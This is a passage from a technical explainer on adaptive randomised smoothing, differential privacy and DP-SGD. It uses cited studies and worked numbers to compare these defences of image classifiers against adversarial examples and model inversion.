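Their starting point is randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise, but their version looks at each copy of the image twice. The first look, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma_1$, goes to a network that decides how much of each pixel to keep. The system applies this mask to the original image, adds fresh noise for the second look, and classifies a combination of the two. The attacker can influence the mask only through the first noisy look, so the proof only has to add up what the two looks reveal:

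$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{d}}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

Here $r$ is the change to each pixel value that the guarantee covers, $d$ is the number of pixel values, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, $p_1$ is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the votes, and $p_2$ is an upper bound on any other class's share. This is the same guarantee as for a single look with noise $\sigma$, so the formula has no penalty for adapting to the image.

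The advantage comes from needing less noise in the second look. Masked pixels can't carry any of the attacker's change, so the system can add less noise to the others. If the mask keeps one ninth of the image, the second look needs only a third as much noise.

Lyu and colleagues tested this by placing CIFAR-10 images on larger, irrelevant backgrounds, a setup they designed to favour a mask that adapts. With 96×96 backgrounds and strong noise, their system was 56.3% accurate, compared with 33.8% for ordinary smoothing. The improvement was small on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where the share certified against changes of up to 0.001 per pixel value rose from 48.9% to 50.5%. Certification with their system takes roughly twice as long.

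A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, while attacks on uncertified defences usually allow changes of 8 levels. The guarantee is so small because $r$ shrinks as the number of pixel values grows. For an ImageNet photograph with $\sigma = 0.5$ and a vote of 90% to 10%, $r$ is 0.0017, or 0.4 brightness levels. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has far fewer pixel values, the same $\sigma$ and vote give about 3 levels.

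*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to a diffusion model that uses the original image at many steps. The system keeps a running total of how much these steps have revealed about the image, and stops using the image when the total reaches a limit. At a high noise level, it provably gave the right answer on unaltered images 46.8% of the time, compared with 38.4% for a method that removes the noise in one step. At a lower noise level it did slightly worse than that method, with 60.4% compared with 62.0%, but this difference could easily be chance because there were only 250 test images.

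### Differential privacy

The rule for adding up several noisy looks comes from differential privacy, which gives a comparable guarantee for training data. It compares two data sets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one record. A random procedure $M$, such as training a network, is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

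The result must therefore be almost as likely without any given record as with it. If $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, an attacker who is initially undecided whether the training data included a particular photograph can become at most 73% sure. This bound holds even if the attacker knows the noise distribution and every other record, and no calculation on the result can weaken it.

DP-SGD is the usual way to train a network with this guarantee. It clips each record's gradient to a maximum length, which limits how far one record can move the weights, and adds enough noise to hide a movement of that size.

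Every release uses up some of the privacy budget. With Gaussian noise, a single number $\mu$ describes the leakage. Detecting whether a record was in the data is at least as hard as deciding whether one random number came from a bell curve centred at 0 or at $\mu$, both with standard deviation 1. Several releases combine as

$$\mu = \sqrt{\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + \dots + \mu_T^2}.$$

If each release has $\mu_t = 0.1$, the attacker can guess correctly at most 52% of the time after one release. After 100 releases, $\mu$ is 1 and the limit is 69%. After 2,500, the limit is 99.4%. The developer can therefore work out in advance when to stop. InstaHide's developers had no such limit from which to calculate how many encodings of a photograph were safe.

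A guarantee against changes to the training data doesn't cover changes to the image being classified. Boenisch and colleagues found signs that digit classifiers trained with DP-SGD are easier to fool with adversarial examples than ordinary ones. A developer who wants both guarantees can add noise during both training and prediction. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) treats the two stages as one random procedure, so a single proof can cover both kinds of change.

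### Why random erasing gives no such bound

Randomised ablation satisfies the inequality above, with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = \Delta$, if we replace the two data sets with two images that differ in $r$ pixels. A $\delta$ of 0.20 is acceptable in a vote because the winner loses at most a fifth of the votes. In privacy, it means that one release in five may directly reveal part of the difference between the data sets.

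The bound is much worse for a gradient. Suppose a hospital sets each entry to zero with probability one half, and replacing one patient's scan would change ten entries. If even one of the ten survives, its exact value shows which scan the hospital used. The chance that all ten are zeroed is 1 in 1,024, so $\delta$ has to be at least 99.9%. A real scan affects far more than ten entries. Gradient Dropout has the same problem, because it fills the gaps with noise but leaves the surviving entries exact apart from a known scaling factor. A useful bound requires adding noise to the surviving entries too.

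Random erasing during training has no bound either, since nothing limits how far the visible part of a photograph can move the weights. A model can memorise something about a photograph even if it never receives the whole image. Levine and Feizi's base classifier for CIFAR-10 received only 75 of an image's 1,024 pixels at a time, almost certainly never the same 75 twice, yet it was 99.3% accurate on its training images and 74.1% accurate on new ones. That gap is clear evidence of memorisation, but it doesn't show that an attacker could reconstruct the training images.

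### One record and a whole class

Even proper differential privacy may not stop model inversion, because it protects single records and the attacker wants to know what a whole class looks like. Revealing this is harmless for many classes, since a picture of a typical cat reveals little about any particular cat. But as *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018) points out, all the images in each class of a face recogniser show the same person, so a picture of the class resembles that person's training photographs.

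Such an attack doesn't depend on memorising any one photograph. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) reports that inversion worked well after a few passes through the training data, as soon as the model could classify new images reasonably well. *GAMIN* (2019) reports successfully inverting a digit classifier despite its training with differential privacy, and suggests that stopping the attack would require hiding all the records of a class together.

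Hiding all of a person's photographs is much harder than hiding one. Applying the inequality once for each of $n$ photographs turns $e^{\varepsilon}$ into $e^{n\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and 100 photographs of one person, this factor has 44 digits, so the bound is meaningless. A developer could instead treat all of a person's photographs as one record, but the finished model would then have to behave almost the same whether or not it had been trained on them, and a face recogniser that does so can't recognise that person.

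Adding more noise can stop inversion in practice, but it often makes the model much less useful. *Reducing Risk of Model Inversion Using Privacy-Guided Training* (2020) describes an early study by Fredrikson and colleagues of a model that recommends drug doses. The privacy settings that stopped the attack made the recommendations so poor that they could have exposed patients to a higher risk of strokes, bleeding and death.

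Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, argue that adding noise to predictions is better than adding it during training when the attacker can only send queries. They attacked a face classifier that reveals only its chosen label. Randomised smoothing at prediction time reduced the attack's success rate to 21% while the classifier stayed 98.4% accurate. DP-SGD reached a similar rate only when accuracy fell to 61.7%. Stronger smoothing reduced the success rate from 73% without protection to 4%.

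These success rates are test results for one attack. Jin and colleagues' proof shows that a released label gives an attacker almost no help in distinguishing the input from others close to it. The proof doesn't cover the success rates or limit what the attacker can learn about the training data. An attacker with the weights can leave the noise out. Jin and colleagues also found that smoothing doesn't stop an outsider from training a copy of the model on its answers. The outsider could then run a gradient attack on the copy, as Li and colleagues did against other defended face recognisers.
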